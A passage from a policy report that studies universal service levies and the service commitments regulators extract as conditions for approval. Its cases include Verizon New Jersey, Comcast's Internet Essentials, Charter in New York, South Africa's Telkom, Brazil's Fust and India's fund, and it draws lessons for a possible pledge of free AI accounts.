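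The verifier checks whether a household qualifies, but a company can still claim for a qualifying household that has stopped using its telephone. Sprint claimed subsidies for about 885,000 customers who were not using the service, and paid $200 million in 2020 to settle the case. In 2024 another mobile company, Q Link Wireless, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to defrauding Lifeline and agreed to repay more than $100 million. A developer that received public money for each free AI account would have the same incentive to claim for accounts that nobody uses.

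Consultants can inflate costs as well. Some help schools apply for E-Rate funding in return for a percentage of it, so they earn more when a school asks for more. In June 2026, the FCC's *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026) proposed banning these percentage fees and registering the consultants.

### The 2020 rural broadband auction

The FCC hoped an auction would stop it from overpaying. In the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund auction of late 2020, it offered up to $16 billion over ten years to companies that would build broadband in places without it. The FCC started with a high subsidy for each area and kept lowering it as companies dropped out, favoring those that promised faster service. The winners agreed to serve about 5.2 million homes and businesses for $9.2 billion, which seemed like a low price.

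But the FCC had asked for only limited information before the bidding and left its detailed review of the winners' finances and engineering until afterwards. LTD Broadband, a small wireless provider, had won the most, $1.3 billion to build in 15 states. SpaceX had won $886 million for its Starlink satellite service. In August 2022 the FCC rejected both after concluding that they could not reliably deliver what they had promised. Many other companies gave up some or all of their areas, and the FCC eventually approved only about $6 billion of the $9.2 billion.

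The FCC did not pay the companies it rejected, so the fund lost less than the headlines suggested. The people in those areas lost more, because other broadband programmes often excluded places that already had a winning bidder. Residents could wait for years and then learn that no one would provide the service.

Defaulting was also cheap, since the usual penalty was $3,000 per violation and the FCC capped it at 15% of the support a bidder had won. Congress has since tightened the rules in section 254 itself. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §254*, applicants must now show technical, financial and operational ability and a sound business plan. The penalty for defaulting before approval must be at least $9,000 per violation, with a base forfeiture of at least 30% of the applicant's total support unless the FCC justifies less. These rules would have made bidding much riskier for LTD. They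 might also discourage small but capable companies from bidding, which would raise the price of serving each area.

### FCC v. Consumers' Research

While the FCC was tightening its programmes, a nonprofit called Consumers' Research tried to have the whole levy struck down. It argued that only Congress can tax, that Congress had given this power to the FCC without setting a limit, and that the FCC had then passed it to USAC, a private company. The Fifth Circuit agreed by nine votes to seven.

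The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three on 27 June 2025. Under the Court's established test, Congress may let an agency make decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that section 254 does so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025) explains that the majority read the word "sufficient" to mean that the FCC must collect enough to fund the programmes, but no more than they need. Consumers' Research had treated the word as permission to collect any amount. Section 254's list of principles also limits what the programmes can be.

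The majority rejected the argument about USAC because the FCC keeps the final decision. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* summarises USAC's role under the holding as "non-binding advice".

Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Supreme Court Declares Universal Service Fund Constitutional, Reversing Fifth Circuit Opinion*, he argued that the contributions work like a tax because companies must pay them and the money supports broad social programmes. In his view, Congress had given legislative power to the FCC and even to a private body.

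The dissenters have a point that the ceiling is loose, because the FCC decides which services to support, and that decision largely determines what amount is "sufficient". But under the ruling, Congress could let an agency set the rate of a levy on AI companies, provided that the law says what the money is for and who should benefit.

### The fund in 2026

Consumers' Research soon won a different case. On 15 October 2026 a panel of the Fifth Circuit held that the FCC had no authority to create USAC. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 requires an agency to get specific permission from Congress before setting up a corporation to act for it. Judge Clement wrote that Congress had never given that permission, and the court struck down the 38.1% contribution factor for the last quarter of 2025 because the FCC had relied on USAC's projections to set it.

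Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, stress that the ruling directly affects only the one quarter at issue and that companies must keep paying, but they see no reason why the same argument would fail against later quarters. Consumers' Research has already challenged those. On 30 November the FCC asked the full court to rehear the case. Neenan (2026), in *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*, reported that the ruling was due to take effect the following week and that the FCC feared immediate disruption. The fund had operated for nearly 30 years before a court found this defect, which Congress could have avoided with one sentence naming the administrator.

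USAC's ownership is also awkward. It belongs to an association of telephone carriers, so companies that pay into the fund and draw from it own the body that handles the money, although the FCC makes the rules. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on reforming USAC's operations and management, as part of what it calls a "top-to-bottom review" of the fund (FCC, 2026).

The larger problem is who pays for the fund. Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Expected to Hit Record 39.3 Percent* (2025) describes one proposal to pay for it from the federal budget and another to make large technology companies contribute. A bipartisan group from both houses of Congress, led by Senators Ben Ray Luján and Deb Fischer, restarted work on reform in June 2025 but had not produced a replacement by the time the FCC calculated the rate for early 2027.

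Funding universal service from the federal budget would spread the cost across all taxpayers and end the surcharge on telephone bills. But Congress would have to approve the money regularly and could cut it in any year, which fits poorly with section 254's requirement of predictable support. A rural company borrowing to build a network over ten years would find it hard to plan around that uncertainty.

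Supporters of charging technology companies argue that video and social media services earn their money over networks the fund helps to build. The companies reply that they already pay for their own cables and data centres, and that people buy broadband to use their services. The companies would probably pass some of the levy on to users or advertisers. But if the levy covered $30 billion of revenue a quarter instead of $7.2 billion, the factor needed to raise the summer 2026 amount would fall from 38.8% to about 7.2%.

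The result would depend on how Congress defined a large technology company. A Senate bill introduced in 2023, the Lowering Broadband Costs for Consumers Act, would have charged broadband providers, as well as online companies with more than $5 billion in annual revenue and more than 3% of the country's broadband traffic. The traffic test fits video streaming, but a chatbot's answers are mostly text and use very little data, so an AI developer could earn many times $5 billion and owe nothing.

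## Promises given for approval: Verizon, Comcast and Charter

The Universal Service Fund pays companies to serve people they would otherwise leave out. A regulator with no money to spend can sometimes get a promise of similar service when a company needs its permission to change how it sets prices or to buy another company. Verizon, Comcast and Charter each made such a bargain, as Royal Mail's buyer later did in Britain. In all three American deals, the company got its approval at the start and had between three and 17 years to keep its promises.

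### Verizon's statewide network in New Jersey

In the early 1990s, New Jersey passed a law that let its Board of Public Utilities loosen the traditional limits on telephone companies' profits. In May 1993 the board approved a new plan for New Jersey Bell, which later became Verizon New Jersey. The plan gave the company some freedom to set its prices, up to a cap. In return, the company promised to bring broadband to its whole territory by the end of 2010, under a modernisation programme called Opportunity New Jersey.

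*In the Matter of Verizon New Jersey, Inc.'s Alleged Failure to Comply* (New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, 2014) gives the definition of broadband. The network had to support "data rates up to 45,000,000 bits per second", or 45 megabits per second (Mbps), "and higher". This sounded extraordinary in 1993, when a fast home modem reached about 0.014 Mbps. But "up to" sets no minimum, so a 1 Mbps line arguably met the definition. High-definition video would need a much faster line, but the plan mentioned it only as an example of what customers would be able to receive. The plan also named no technology, although many residents thought it promised optical fibre. It rested on stated assumptions about technology, markets and the economy, which gave the company grounds to ask for changes later.

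For years Verizon reported that it was meeting its commitment with DSL, which sends data over copper telephone lines, and the board did not object. In March 2012, more than a year after the deadline, the board ordered Verizon to show why the company should not be found in breach. Verizon replied that it had equipped all its exchanges and that broadband had reached more than 99% of the state's census blocks. But a count of blocks does not show how many homes within them can get service. An association of county governments told the board that 2% to 7% of residents and businesses in seven counties had no fixed broadband network.

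In April 2014 the board unanimously approved a settlement that its staff had negotiated with Verizon, according to the Benton Institute's *Regulators approve settlement with Verizon over broadband rollout*. The settlement defined broadband as service at "no less than the minimum speed" of the DSL that Verizon was then selling. Opponents pointed out that DSL fell short of even the federal standard of the day, 4 Mbps for downloads. Verizon could use any technology, including 4G mobile service, or pay another company to provide a satellite connection.

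The settlement also replaced Verizon's duty to build with a duty to respond to requests for service. This applied only if at least 35 homes or small businesses in one census tract asked. Each had to lack both cable broadband and 4G coverage, sign a one-year contract and pay a $100 deposit. Verizon then had nine months to arrange the service, or 15 if it met delays outside its control. The whole process would end by December 2017.

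Once 35 customers had triggered service in a tract, anyone there who signed a contract and paid the deposit could get it. The board explained this to the many objectors who thought Verizon could stop after connecting 35. However, a tract usually contains 1,200 to 8,000 people, and a hamlet with 20 unserved homes in an otherwise connected tract could never reach the threshold.

The two sides also disagreed about what Verizon had received. New Networks Institute, a critic of the company, said customers had overpaid by $15 billion to $16 billion for upgrades that never came. The board replied that it had never dedicated a surcharge, a price increase or a tax break to the programme. Verizon added that its price for basic telephone service had not risen between 1985 and 2008. The board was right that nobody had earmarked money for broadband, but freedom over prices was still valuable. The 2014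 order does not estimate that value, so the state had no figure for what it should recover if Verizon fell short.

Rate Counsel, the state office that represents utility customers, wanted the board to make Verizon meet its original commitment by a fixed date, and it appealed that May (New Jersey Division of Rate Counsel, 2014). Some towns in southern New Jersey eventually got more by bringing their own case. Speed Matters' *New Jersey towns reach settlement with Verizon* describes a deal with a county and 17 towns that required Verizon to maintain its copper lines, track complaints and bring fibre to certain places. Verizon (2017) told the board that Rate Counsel had also signed the deal. The towns got these terms because they had standing to petition the regulator.

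OpenAI's promise of "frontier models" to scientists is as elastic as "up to 45 Mbps".

### Comcast's cheap internet for poor families

In 2010 Comcast, the largest American cable company, wanted to buy NBCUniversal. On 22 December it offered the FCC additional promises, including broadband for low-income households at $9.95 a month. The next day the FCC announced that it was moving to approve the deal, according to Next TV's *Comcast to Offer $9.95 Broadband to Low-Income Households*. The FCC issued its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2011) in January, and Comcast named the broadband programme Internet Essentials.

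Rosston and Wallsten set out the terms in *Increasing Low-Income Broadband Adoption Through Private Incentives* (2020). Comcast had to charge $9.95 with no installation or modem fee, sell families a computer for less than $150 and offer training in using the internet. A household qualified if it had a child eligible for free school lunches, owed Comcast no money and had not had Comcast broadband in the previous 90 days. The programme had to run for at least three school years.

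These terms are much more precise than New Jersey's, but the FCC didn't require Comcast to enroll a minimum number of families and set no measure of success, as the Center for Public Integrity's *Comcast-Time Warner deal may hinge on anemic low-cost Internet plan* (2014) pointed out. Comcast could therefore meet every condition while signing up very few people.

Sign-ups were slow at first. Fewer than 50,000 families had joined when Comcast first relaxed the eligibility rules and doubled the download speed to 3 Mbps, according to Stop the Cap!'s *Comcast Expands Internet Essentials Program, Relaxing Qualifications and Doubling Speed*. Families had to file paperwork to prove they qualified, which was especially hard for people with several jobs, according to Free Press' *Study Inadvertently Proves Need for Lower Broadband Prices*. A family already struggling to pay Comcast's normal price had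 to cancel and wait three months before it could join.

Comcast told a Senate committee that it had connected more than 220,000 households in the first 22 months. By mid-2015 the total was 500,000, including households that had since left. Rosston and Wallsten estimated that about 3.1 million households in Comcast's territory were eligible that year, so at most about 16% were subscribers.

### How many of the families were new to broadband

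Comcast has said that 90% of Internet Essentials customers had no broadband at home before they joined. But home internet was spreading among poor families everywhere, so some of these customers would have bought it without the programme.

To estimate the programme's effect on internet use, Rosston and Wallsten compared eligible families in Comcast's territory with families in other cable companies' areas who would have qualified. They used Census Bureau surveys from 2011, when the programme was just starting, and 2015, and a federal coverage map showing which companies served each county. If the programme worked, internet use should have grown faster among families in Comcast's territory.

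The share of eligible families with internet at home rose by 10.2 percentage points in Comcast's territory, from 63.8% to 74.0%, and by 5.7 points elsewhere. That difference could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for income, household size, competition and other differences, the researchers estimated the programme's effect at 6.9 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.6 to 13. They also looked at households with similarly low incomes that could not join because they had no school-age children. Internet use among these households grew no faster in Comcast's territory than elsewhere, which makes it less likely that something other than the programme explains the larger rise among eligible families.

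The next step was to turn percentage points into households. The number of eligible families with internet in Comcast's territory had grown by about 432,000. Rosston and Wallsten sorted the 500,000 sign-ups as follows:

- about 292,000 households came online because of the programme (6.9/10.2 of the growth)
- about 140,000 would have bought broadband anyway
- about 68,000 switched from another provider

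On these figures, 58% of sign-ups were households that the programme had brought online. That share is probably too high, because part of the growth of 432,000 came from an increase in the number of eligible families between 2011 and 2015, which Comcast did not cause. Applying the 6.9 points to the 3.08 million eligible families gives about 212,000 households, or 42% of sign-ups. However, the 500,000 sign-ups include families who had left, which makes both percentages too low. Because the confidence interval is so wide, the study is good evidence that the programme brought some families online, but only weak evidence of how many.

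The study found no clear effect on computer ownership or online job training, so the $150 computers and the classes may have achieved little. Comcast supports the Technology Policy Institute, which Wallsten runs, and Rosston had consulted for the company on mergers, but Comcast gave neither researcher data or help with the study.

Even 42% would be respectable for a subsidy of this kind, since many Lifeline recipients would probably buy a telephone anyway. The 90-day rule may partly explain the result. By excluding families who were already paying Comcast, it protected Comcast's revenue and directed the offer towards people without broadband.

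### Why Comcast kept the programme going

Internet Essentials may not have cost Comcast much. Rosston and Wallsten estimated that the 360,000 households that were new to Comcast brought in $3.6 million a month. They estimated that Comcast lost about $2.5 million a month on the 140,000 households that would otherwise have paid a normal price, assumed to be $28 a month. That left a gain of $1.1 million a month before the cost of serving the new customers, which Rosston and Wallsten did not know.

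In March 2014, as the required three years were running out, Comcast also needed regulators to approve its $45.2 billion purchase of Time Warner Cable. It announced that Internet Essentials would continue "indefinitely" and would expand to Time Warner Cable's territory if the deal went through, according to TechZone360's *Comcast Highlights Low-income Broadband in Quest for TWC Merger Approval* (2014). Next TV's *Low-Income Kids Latest Comcast-TWC Battleground* reported that opponents of the takeover attacked the programme's record and that Comcast defended it as one of the most successful private efforts of its kind.

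Comcast abandoned the takeover in 2015 but kept the programme. In 2016 it extended eligibility to households in federally assisted housing, even those without children, and it reported 1.5 million connections by 2018. By then the programme was bringing in customers and good publicity, and Comcast could expect to need regulators' goodwill again. An AI developer that expected to need a series of approvals would have a similar reason to keep a promise after it expired.

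### Charter's 145,000 addresses in New York

In 2015 Charter asked New York's Public Service Commission to approve its purchase of Time Warner Cable's business in the state. The commission could approve the deal only if it was in the public interest, which it took to mean that the benefits had to outweigh the harms. Charter Communications (2015) argued that the deal passed this test without any extra conditions. The commission disagreed, and in January 2016 it approved the merger with conditions.

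The most valuable condition required Charter to extend its network past 145,000 more homes and businesses in less populated parts of the state within four years. These addresses had to be "unserved", meaning they could get less than 25 Mbps, or "underserved", meaning they could get 25 to 99.9 Mbps. The commission valued this condition at about $290 million, two-thirds of the total benefit it expected from the merger.

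Charter missed the first deadline, reporting that it had reached 15,164 addresses by May 2017 instead of the required 36,250. The commission then agreed to a new timetable with targets every six months and the same final deadline of May 2020. Charter provided a $12 million letter of credit, a bank's guarantee of payment. It would forfeit $1 million for each target it missed and another $1 million if it had not caught up three months later.

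These penalties were tiny compared with the cost of building. Each six-month step added about 21,600 addresses, and Charter could skip a whole step for about $92 per address. The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Denying Petitions for Rehearing and Reconsideration and Revoking Approval* (2018) found that the $12 million was a poor incentive for a company that could save "tens of millions of dollars" by not building.

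In January 2018 Charter reported that it had reached 42,889 addresses, above the target of 36,771. But 12,467 of them were in New York City. Time Warner Cable had announced in 2014 that all its customers there could get speeds of up to 300 Mbps, so none of these addresses should have been unserved or underserved. The commission disqualified 18,363 addresses in all, including some where a network already existed and others in areas where the state was paying another company to build. That left 24,526, a third below the target.

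Charter Communications (2018) replied that the condition's plain text should determine which addresses counted and that the commission could not change the terms two years after the merger had closed. It also argued that the condition had legal force only because Charter had agreed to it. Charter's original acceptance letter had reserved its legal rights, and the commission made it write another accepting the terms unconditionally. The commission had a much stronger argument about New York City, which is clearly not a less populated area. Its case for excluding the state-subsidised areas seems to rest more on the condition's purpose than on its wording, and one more sentence in the 2016 order could have settled whether those areas counted.

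The commission's staff checked Charter's claims with field visits, online maps and the company's contracts with cities. They also checked applications to attach cables to utility poles, which was a clever test because a cable company can hardly extend an overhead network without leaving a record with the poles' owners. Charter had claimed more than 4,000 addresses in Buffalo, Rochester, Syracuse and three other cities, but it had no active applications to expand its network in any of them. The commission concluded that Charter had built nothing new there.

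Charter fell further behind in June 2018, when the commission accepted 33,908 addresses against a target of 58,417. The 2017 agreement had made the $1 million forfeits the only penalty unless Charter missed two targets in a row by more than 15%, which it had now done. On 27 July the commission revoked its approval of the merger and told Charter to stop operating in the areas it had bought from Time Warner Cable. It gave Charter 60 days to produce a plan for handing the business to another company. Charter replied that it had reached more than 86,000 homes and businesses (Pressman, 2018, *Charter Fails To Offer Broadband To Enough New York Residents*).

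### What Charter agreed to in 2019

The merger had closed more than two years earlier and affected about 2.6 million customers. Removing their cable company would have been very disruptive, and Charter could have fought the order in court. But Charter could not be sure of winning, and it said it settled to avoid a costly legal battle (Associated Press, 2019). The commission approved the settlement in July 2019, and Charter kept its business.

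Charter now had until 30 September 2021 to reach 145,000 addresses, 16 months longer than before, but all of them had to be in upstate New York. Tellus Venture Associates' *Charter and the State New York settle on terms* reports that it also agreed to provide $12 million for other broadband projects. According to the Benton Institute's *New York, Charter reach settlement*, the two sides agreed that Charter had reached 64,827 addresses so far. That was well below the 86,000 Charter had claimed a year earlier, and it left more than 80,000 still to reach.

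Charter would now pay $2,800 for each address it missed, according to TechSpot's *Charter Communications will spend more than $600 million*, about 30 times the penalty under the 2017 agreement. Stop the Cap!'s *New York PSC Approves Settlement Deal with Charter Communications* (2019) reports that state officials expected the company to invest more than $600 million, more than double the benefit they had estimated in 2016. That is about $4,100 for each of the 145,000 addresses. Charter would earn revenue from many of them, but at the most expensive ones, paying the penalty might still have been cheaper than building.

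Charter's other promises received less attention. The New York State Comptroller audited the commission's work from 2015 to July 2019 and found that the commission had no equipment to test whether Charter had raised its internet speeds. Charter had also promised free broadband to 50 schools, libraries and similar places. By its 2018 annual report it had connected none, and the order had set no deadline. The auditors calculated that the state should have collected $5 million in penalties but had collected $1 million. Officials said the litigation that led to the new settlement had prevented them from collecting the rest. They disputed many of the findings but accepted the recommendations.

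### How the terms compare

| | Verizon | Comcast | Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could outsiders measure? | Coverage, but with no minimum speed | Price and eligibility, but no target for families reached | 145,000 addresses below a stated speed |
| Who checked? | The board, mainly from Verizon's reports | Comcast counted its own sign-ups | State staff, with field visits and pole records |
| What was the penalty? | No fixed amount | None for low take-up | About $92 an address, later $2,800, and loss of the merger approval |
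| When did the duty end? | 2010, then a weaker duty until 2017 at the latest | After three school years, but Comcast continued | May 2020, later September 2021 |

Charter had the clearest target and the most bitter dispute, but the target allowed the commission to prove that the company was behind. New Jersey's board could not prove this about Verizon because it had accepted DSL for years under a definition with no minimum. If the board had objected to the first report that counted DSL, either Verizon would have had over a decade less precedent to rely on, or the two sides would have had to agree on a minimum while there was still time to build.

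Charter's case also suggests that a severe penalty does not make up for a weak one. The commission had few options between taking $1 million from Charter, which was too little to matter, and taking away its business, which was so drastic that both sides had good reason to avoid it. A penalty for each missing address, set above the cost of serving that address, would have given Charter a reason to build without threatening anyone's service.

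### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Critics of merger conditions argue that companies often win approval by promising things they already planned to do. In its NBCUniversal deal, Comcast promised to extend broadband to 400,000 more homes over three years. Next TV's *Analysis: FCC Sets Low Broadband Bar For Comcast* reported that the company should easily exceed this in the normal course of business. Comcast also promised to "continue" selling internet service without a television package. Next TV's *FCC Conditions Include Offering Stand-Alone Internet AccessService* said this mostly put existing practice in writing, though with an unusually specific speed and price.

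The complaint came up again in 2026, when the FCC approved Charter's $34.5 billion merger with Cox, another cable company. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the deal, said the FCC had not required Charter to do anything "it wasn’t already planning to do", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves $34.5 Billion Charter-Cox Merger*.

A promise to continue a service can still have value, because the company may later want to stop. The condition gave the FCC something to enforce when it later took action over how Comcast was selling the stand-alone service. Next TV's *Comcast Settles NBCU Deal Complaint* reports that Comcast agreed to extend the condition, make a payment and adopt a compliance plan.

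Rosston and Wallsten's study answers only part of the objection. It suggests that roughly half of the sign-ups would not have happened without Internet Essentials, but it cannot show whether Comcast would have launched the programme without the merger. Cox started a similar programme in 2012, so cable companies did sometimes see reasons to offer cheap plans. However, Cox may have been following Comcast's example, and its programme had reached only about 15,000 households by mid-2014.

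The evidence from New York is stronger. Charter had opposed any extra conditions, repeatedly missed its targets and tried to fill the gap with city addresses, which suggests that it had not been planning to build upstate anyway. State rules and its contracts with New York City already required it to serve those city addresses, so counting them would have given Charter credit for work it already had to do. The commission prevented this by checking Charter's claims against its existing obligations.

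A company is therefore most likely to resist the promises that are most likely to change what it does, so a perfect record of compliance may just mean that the regulator asked for too little. To find out, the regulator needs to see the company's investment plans before negotiating and count only promises that go beyond them.

State regulators asked for more than the FCC in the Cox merger. Charter Communications (2026) told Pennsylvania's regulator that the companies accepted New York's conditions in March 2026. In August, California's utility regulator, the CPUC, adopted two settlements with consumer groups and added five conditions of its own. Fierce Network's *Charter, Cox become largest cable company in U.S. after California approval* lists new plans for low-income customers, $30 million for digital inclusion and at least $275 million for network upgrades. The companies must also give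 50 community institutions free broadband for five years.

The low-income plans and the free connections are probably real additions. The $275 million is harder to judge because cable companies regularly upgrade their networks, and we would need to know how much Charter would have spent anyway. A promise by OpenAI to keep offering a free version of ChatGPT would raise the same difficulty, since it already offers one to attract users. A regulator would need to specify a level of service above what the company already planned to give away.

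## Licence targets in South Africa and unspent funds in Brazil and India

In 1997 South Africa gave its national telephone company, Telkom, a target for installing lines that was as easy to count as Charter's in New York. Telkom installed more than 99% of the lines it owed over five years, but the number of working lines rose by only a quarter of the number installed. Brazil and India raised money for universal service through levies on telecom companies, but much of it never reached the people it was meant for.

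### Telkom's five-year monopoly

In 1998, about 51% of South Africa's urban households had a telephone, compared with 5% of rural ones. The first governments after apartheid wanted to close this gap, but Telkom and the treasury were both heavily in debt. Hodge (2003) explains in *Universal Service through Rollout Targets and Licence Conditions* that the government settled on selling 30% of Telkom and protecting the company from fixed-line competition for five years, so that it could earn enough to pay for expansion.

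In return, Telkom had to install 2.69 million new lines and 120,000 payphones, or 2.81 million connections in all. About 1.68 million of the lines had to go to areas with fewer than five lines per 100 people. Under the licence, Telkom would owe 450 rand (R450) for each of the first 100,000 missing lines, R900 for each one after that, R2,250 for each missing payphone and R1,125 for each unconnected village.

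Telkom installed more than 900,000 lines in the first two years, over 120,000 more than the licence required, according to the Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *Telkom*, a record of the company's briefing to parliament. Telkom's *Form 20-F* (2003), an annual report for American investors, shows that the company ultimately missed its target by 16,448 lines, having installed 2,673,552 by May 2002. It beat its targets for payphones and poorly served areas but connected only 2,699 of the 3,204 villages. In the last year it had chosen not to install lines where doing so was "not economical".

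Telkom estimated its own penalties for all its missed targets, including those for service quality, and paid about R15 million. The missing lines, at R450 each, account for R7.4 million of that. Telkom's group revenue in the year to March 2002 was R34.2 billion.

### Four lines installed for every line gained

Hodge compared the lines Telkom installed each year with the lines still in service. Telkom had 4.258 million lines in 1997, just before the programme began.

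| Year to March | New lines installed | Lines in service at year end | Total installed since 1997 | Net gain since 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 354,000 | 4,645,000 | 354,000 | 387,000 |
| 1999 | 495,000 | 5,075,000 | 849,000 | 817,000 |
| 2000 | 621,000 | 5,492,000 | 1,470,000 | 1,234,000 |
| 2001 | 630,000 | 4,961,000 | 2,100,000 | 703,000 |
| 2002 | 570,000 | 4,925,000 | 2,670,000 | 667,000 |

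Telkom installed 2.67 million lines, but its network grew by only 667,000 because it also lost about 2 million. Most of the losses came after Telkom began enforcing payment more strictly in the 2001 financial year. It disconnected 1.16 million lines that year and 606,000 the next. Some of those customers would have moved or cancelled anyway, but Hodge judged that the disconnections went well beyond normal turnover.

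The licence target was for lines installed, so none of this affected the penalties. If the target had been for the net gain in lines, Telkom would have missed it by about 2.02 million. It would have owed R45 million for the first 100,000 missing lines and about R1.73 billion for the rest, a total of more than 100 times what it paid.

Hodge estimated that R17 billion of investment was wasted on disconnected lines. Spread over 2 million lines, that is about R8,500 each, or 19 times the basic penalty for not building a line. When a customer was unlikely to keep paying, Telkom would have saved money by accepting the penalty, and the country would have lost very little.

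### Higher call prices and cheaper mobiles

Telkom's licence capped its average price increase at 1.5 percentage points below inflation, but until 2003 the price of a single service could rise by up to 20 points more than inflation each year. Telkom used this freedom to raise the price of local calls and cut that of long-distance calls, where it expected competition. Between 1997 and 2003, the average price per minute of calls from home telephones roughly doubled after adjusting for inflation. Part of the increase came from people making more calls to mobile phones, which cost more than other calls. Without that change, the rise would have been 49% or 66%, depending on the plan.

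Hodge found that these increases did not drive poor households off the network. The monthly charge on the prepaid plan was 28% lower in real terms than the standard charge had been in 1997. A household that had spent R60 a month or less on its telephone could switch to that plan without paying more, while one that had spent R100 would pay a third more.

Mobile phones probably mattered more. A prepaid mobile had no monthly charge, so it was cheaper than Telkom's prepaid line for anyone who spent less than about R82 a month, enough for 41 minutes of calls. The share of households with a fixed line fell from 29.2% in 1998 to 28.7% in 2001, while the share with any kind of telephone rose from 30.6% to 39.9% overall and from 4.8% to 13.2% in rural areas. Many people who lost a Telkom line therefore still had a phone, and the cost of the failed target fell mainly on the customers who had paid monopoly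 prices for it. Telkom was partly protected because it owned half of Vodacom, the largest mobile company.

Officials had not given the mobile companies targets for household connections, partly because they considered mobile phones a luxury, but they did require public telephones in poorly served areas. Vodacom had to provide 22,000 by June 1999 and had more than 28,500 in service by 2003, many in small phone shops. A shared telephone suits people who cannot commit to a monthly bill. Hodge warned, though, that when a company beats its target easily, the government may have given away too much in exchange.

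Hodge faulted officials for signing a licence with no procedure for renegotiating its targets once disconnections began, not for failing to foresee prepaid mobiles. The regulator also relied on Telkom's annual accounts instead of monitoring connections itself. It did not reach a deal that let indebted customers move to the prepaid plan until June 2002, after the monopoly had ended and about 1.7 million lines had been lost. A binding pledge of free AI accounts would likewise need a date for reviewing whether accounts were still the right thing to supply.

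South Africa's regulator, ICASA, is still revising Telkom's duties. Its *Draft Amendment* (2025) invited comment in October 2025 on Telkom's request to change them. Under the proposal, as ITWeb describes it, Telkom would supply free Wi-Fi at public service centres, with up to 2 gigabytes a month for each user, and fix faults within five working days. This duty would last as long as the licence, so Telkom could not meet it just by installing the equipment.

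### How Brazil collected billions and spent R$341,000

Under a levy, companies must contribute money but do not have to build the networks themselves. Brazil created its fund, Fust, in 2000. Telecom companies pay it 1% of their gross operating revenue, and it also receives part of the fees that finance the telecom regulator.

Brazil's universal service fund had collected R$20.5 billion by the end of 2016. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, found that only R$341,000 of this, about R$1 in every R$60,000, had gone to extending telecom services, according to Congresso em Foco's *Bolsonaro veta universalização da banda larga em escolas públicas*. The government had lifted the restrictions on R$15.2 billion and used it mainly to pay public debt and pensions.

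The law made the money hard to spend as intended. A presentation by the TCU quotes a rule requiring projects to fit the government's general plan of universal service targets. The fund's purpose was to spread fixed telephones, as Moura Filho and Morais explain in a Brazilian Treasury journal. Brazilians increasingly wanted mobile phones and internet access, so the fund was tied to a service that was becoming less important.

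Officials were also slow to plan. *A arrecadação e a destinação dos fundos das telecomunicações* (Cunha, 2015) reports that a 2005 audit faulted the government for making policy without first diagnosing what people needed. According to the Revista do TCU, Brazil's federal audit court (TCU) blamed the communications ministry for leaving the money unused when the total was still about R$4 billion. But the court may have contributed to the problem. Adami, in a University of São Paulo thesis, identifies both the TCU and the economy ministry as "veto agents", bodies whose objections could block a change of policy. While the money stayed in the treasury, it helped to pay for other government spending.

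Congress rewrote the fund's purposes in December 2020. As amended, Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 9.998, de 17 de agosto de 2000* (2000) covers the expansion, use and quality of telecom networks generally, new connection technologies, and the reduction of regional inequality.

Spending took several more years to start. Conexis' *Fundos Setoriais 2023* (2024) puts the total spent in the sector from 2001 to the end of 2023 at R$220 million. By the end of 2024 the total was R$1.5 billion, according to Conexis' *Fundos Setoriais 2024* (2025), so Brazil spent several times as much in 2024 as in the previous 23 years together. The levy raised R$1.58 billion in 2021, R$1.54 billion in 2022, R$1.32 billion in 2023 and R$1.19 billion in 2024, so spending in 2024 may have matched that year's receipts for the first time.

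Conexis represents the operators that pay the levy, so it has a reason to make the fund look bad. It reports that Brazil has spent 2.4% of the fund's receipts, which total R$62.6 billion after adjusting for inflation. Without that adjustment, receipts total R$32.4 billion and the share spent is still below 5%.

### India's levy and its annual budget

India has spent a far larger share of its levy than Brazil, but only about half. Since April 2002, telecom companies have paid 5% of their adjusted gross revenue (broadly, their income from telecom services) for universal service. India's parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology reported in March 2026 that the levy had raised ₹1,877 billion by the end of November 2025. Of this, ₹949 billion (more than $10 billion) remained unspent.

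| Period | Collected | Disbursed | Share disbursed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 to March 2023 | ₹127 billion | ₹35 billion | 28% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | ₹182 billion | ₹77 billion | 42% |
| April 2002 to November 2025 | ₹1,877 billion | ₹929 billion | 49% |

The figures for the two single years come from Dataful's *Year-wise Status of Universal Service Obligation Funds (USOF)*.

The levy goes first into the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account. The universal service programme receives money only when the finance ministry includes the funding in the annual budget and parliament approves it. The programme's entitlement to the money never lapses, but no rule sets a deadline for the government to release it. In the United States, by contrast, carriers' contributions go to the programmes without an annual vote in Congress.

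Business Standard's *Speed up broadband roll-out* noted that India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), has repeatedly criticised this arrangement. The problem extends beyond telephones. CAG's *Report No. 16 of 2025* (2025) found that by March 2024 the government had failed to transfer ₹3,693 billion of various levies to the reserve funds meant to hold them.

However, the budget cannot explain all of the recent underspending. For the year to March 2026, the government budgeted ₹284 billion for universal service, then cut this to ₹96.5 billion because the projects could not spend it all. By December, the projects had spent ₹56 billion. Most of the cut fell on BharatNet, a programme to bring broadband to India's roughly 264,000 village councils. Officials blamed repeated tenders, slow permission to lay cables, the monsoon and the late appointment of engineers to approve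 the work.

Parliament has also widened what the money can pay for. Under Indian Kanoon's *Section 24 in The Telecommunications Act, 2023* (2023), the old fund became Digital Bharat Nidhi in June 2024. It can now support poorly served urban areas, pilot projects, and research and development. By February 2026 officials had approved research grants of nearly ₹5.4 billion, half of it for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. This research may be worthwhile, but it will not connect villages soon. The bottleneck also remains, because the levy still passes through the Consolidated Fund.

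### What "service ready" meant

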